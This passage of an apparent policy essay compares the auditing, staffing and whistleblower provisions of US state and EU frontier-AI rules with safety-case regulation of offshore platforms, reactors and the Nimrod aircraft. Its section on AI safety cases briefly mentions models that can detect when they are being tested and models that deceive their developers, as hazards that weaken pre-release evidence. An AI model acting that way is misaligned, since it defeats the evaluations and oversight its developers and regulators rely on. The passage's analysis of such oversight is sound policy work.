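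The audit could still be quite thorough. The auditor has to check compliance with a whole section of the Act, which includes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore compare a company's public claims with its private documents, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so an accurate statement that leaves out the uncertainty might pass.

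Christoph explains that, besides reading documents, the European AI Office can evaluate a model directly, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts. These powers are the nearest legal equivalent to sending an inspector aboard an offshore platform.

### Too few reviewers

In May 2026, Christoph described the AI Office's unit for the most powerful models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, HSE's offshore division had 226 staff before the first safety cases arrived.

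California and Illinois have given the work to their emergency agencies, and New York has given it to its financial regulator. These bodies must review reports of serious incidents but need not review the companies' safety arguments.

Reviewing frontier AI may not take many people. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about 28 person-weeks. If five developers each needed four such reviews a year, the total would be about 550 person-weeks, enough work for about 12 people. Checking the answers against working systems would take many more. Even so, a government could easily afford the reviewers. It would have more trouble finding them, because people who understand frontier models well enough to review them can also work for the companies that build them.

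### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Illinois Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result of the audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose another one the next year. Offshore verifiers work under a similar arrangement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 40 researchers and policy specialists, proposes stronger protection for auditors' independence. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Several contributors work for organisations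 that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing as well as experience of it.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill with a similar aim, under which the government would license the organisations that audit frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea.

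Independence would not have been enough on the Nimrod, because QinetiQ was a separate company and still did not read the reports. The Illinois Act addresses this more directly by requiring the auditor to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and the lead auditor to sign. An auditor could still read carelessly, but it would have to lie in writing to hide that it had read nothing.

The audit is also narrow. It mainly checks whether the company complied with the Act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Lord Cullen's railway inquiry heard much the same complaint about auditors.

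### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Rolls-Royce had seven weeks just to agree a plan for answering ONR's observation about a fire. Another observation took 14 months to close, and a company working at Google DeepMind's pace would release about 35 models in that time.

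This comparison overstates the problem. Successive models from one company may have a lot in common, and a reviewer does not need to start again each time, just as ONR's specialists did not at Hunterston B. But the reviewer would need to know which changes matter, and a developer can't always predict how a new round of training will change a model's behaviour.

At the same pace, about 30 models would come out between one annual audit and the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every audit finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as management, carry out extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and monitor the fastest-changing parts by computer. ONR similarly limited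 its permission for Hunterston B to about six months of operation.

The state laws also set late deadlines for reporting. A company must report when it gives outsiders access to a model, but it may already have been using the model itself. For internal use, the laws normally require only a summary of the company's risk assessments every three months. They don't require the company to show anyone outside a safety argument before training starts, when a reviewer could still influence how the company builds the model. Offshore companies did have to send HSE design cases, though HSE complained about some that arrived too late to influence the design.

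### Reports from staff

California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

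Illinois copied much of this but left out the rule on the burden of proof. New York's Act has no section on staff.

California's definition leaves out some people who might notice a problem first, such as an engineer who maintains the monitoring software but has no formal responsibility for risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects these people, but the new law doesn't.

California's protection is strong on paper. But offshore workers also have a legal right to report in confidence, and some still believed that managers could identify them. A safety team at an AI company may be small enough for colleagues to guess who wrote an anonymous report. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from staff, which should give some idea of whether people trust the system.

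### What AI safety cases have left out

Researchers who propose safety cases for AI often point out that other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this precedent is relevant only if AI developers adopt the methods as well as the name. They find that much of the established practice is missing.

Their main criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because they made careful choices throughout its design, not just because the test aircraft didn't crash. An AI safety case based on pre-release tests shows mainly that the developer looked for problems and found none. That evidence is even weaker if the model can detect when it is being tested.

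In one worked example, the danger is that a model could help someone make a weapon. The model learned the relevant facts from its training text, and the developer cannot remove all of them. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the risk that remains. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk. With this record, a reviewer could ask whether the developer could reasonably have removed more of the dangerous text, a question that might never occur to someone who saw only the final test scores.

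Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that puts evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Kelly had found the same gap in conventional safety cases. Feakins and colleagues want developers to use hazard logs too, and think published test results and system cards are a good start. But a system card does not normally list every known hazard with its status and the person responsible. With such a list, an outsider could count the hazards still open, which nobody did on the Nimrod.

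The top claim in their sample argument is that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, but the argument covers only two hazards, weapons and a model that deceives its developers. Although it is meant as an illustration, a reviewer would immediately ask about other hazards. The precedent is also weaker than their reasoning suggests. Habli, one of the three authors, had helped to write the 2016 review that found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them.

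### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to describe this. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses one system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the whole company. They recommend the second level as the next goal for the leading developers.

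At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They think neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet, and want companies and governments to pay for the research that would make them feasible.

HSE's acceptance of an offshore safety case would rank low on this scale, because the inspector took the operator's facts as given. British regulators could also inspect the installation and prosecute, so they never relied on reading the safety case alone to detect a dishonest company. An AI auditor who has neither power needs a higher level of assurance from the audit itself.

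### Whether the comparison holds

Reviewers of reactors and platforms could check arguments because engineers understood the underlying physics fairly well. ONR's advisers could predict the cracking at Hunterston B themselves. Nobody can similarly calculate how often a model trained by a certain method will pursue aims its developer did not intend. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the numerical methods of safety engineering will probably work poorly for frontier AI. A regulator with the power to refuse a model would often have to decide without those methods. It might block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one and reassure everybody, as QinetiQ's approval reassured the Nimrod team.

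Regulators adopted goal-setting rules partly because fixed rules could not keep up with new technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three state laws on similar grounds, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against prescriptive rules, but a safety case requirement is not a prescriptive rule. Cullen also had doubts about detailed rules, but he still wanted a regulator to probe each company's argument. The speed of change is therefore not a reason for the law to require only publication.

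Goal-setting still requires knowledge, but it moves the hard work from the people who write the rules to the people who review the arguments. Offshore assessors did not have a rule for every platform, but they knew how gas spreads and burns. If AI reviewers lack comparable knowledge, requiring them by law to accept or refuse each argument will not give it to them.

Hunterston B suggests a way to regulate when knowledge is incomplete. The gap in EDF's predictions did little harm because EDF had committed to a measurable limit with a wide margin and could not restart the reactor without ONR's agreement. AI developers could commit to similar limits without a complete theory of how their models work. Anthropic already has such a limit in its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, but the company itself decides whether it has crossed that threshold.
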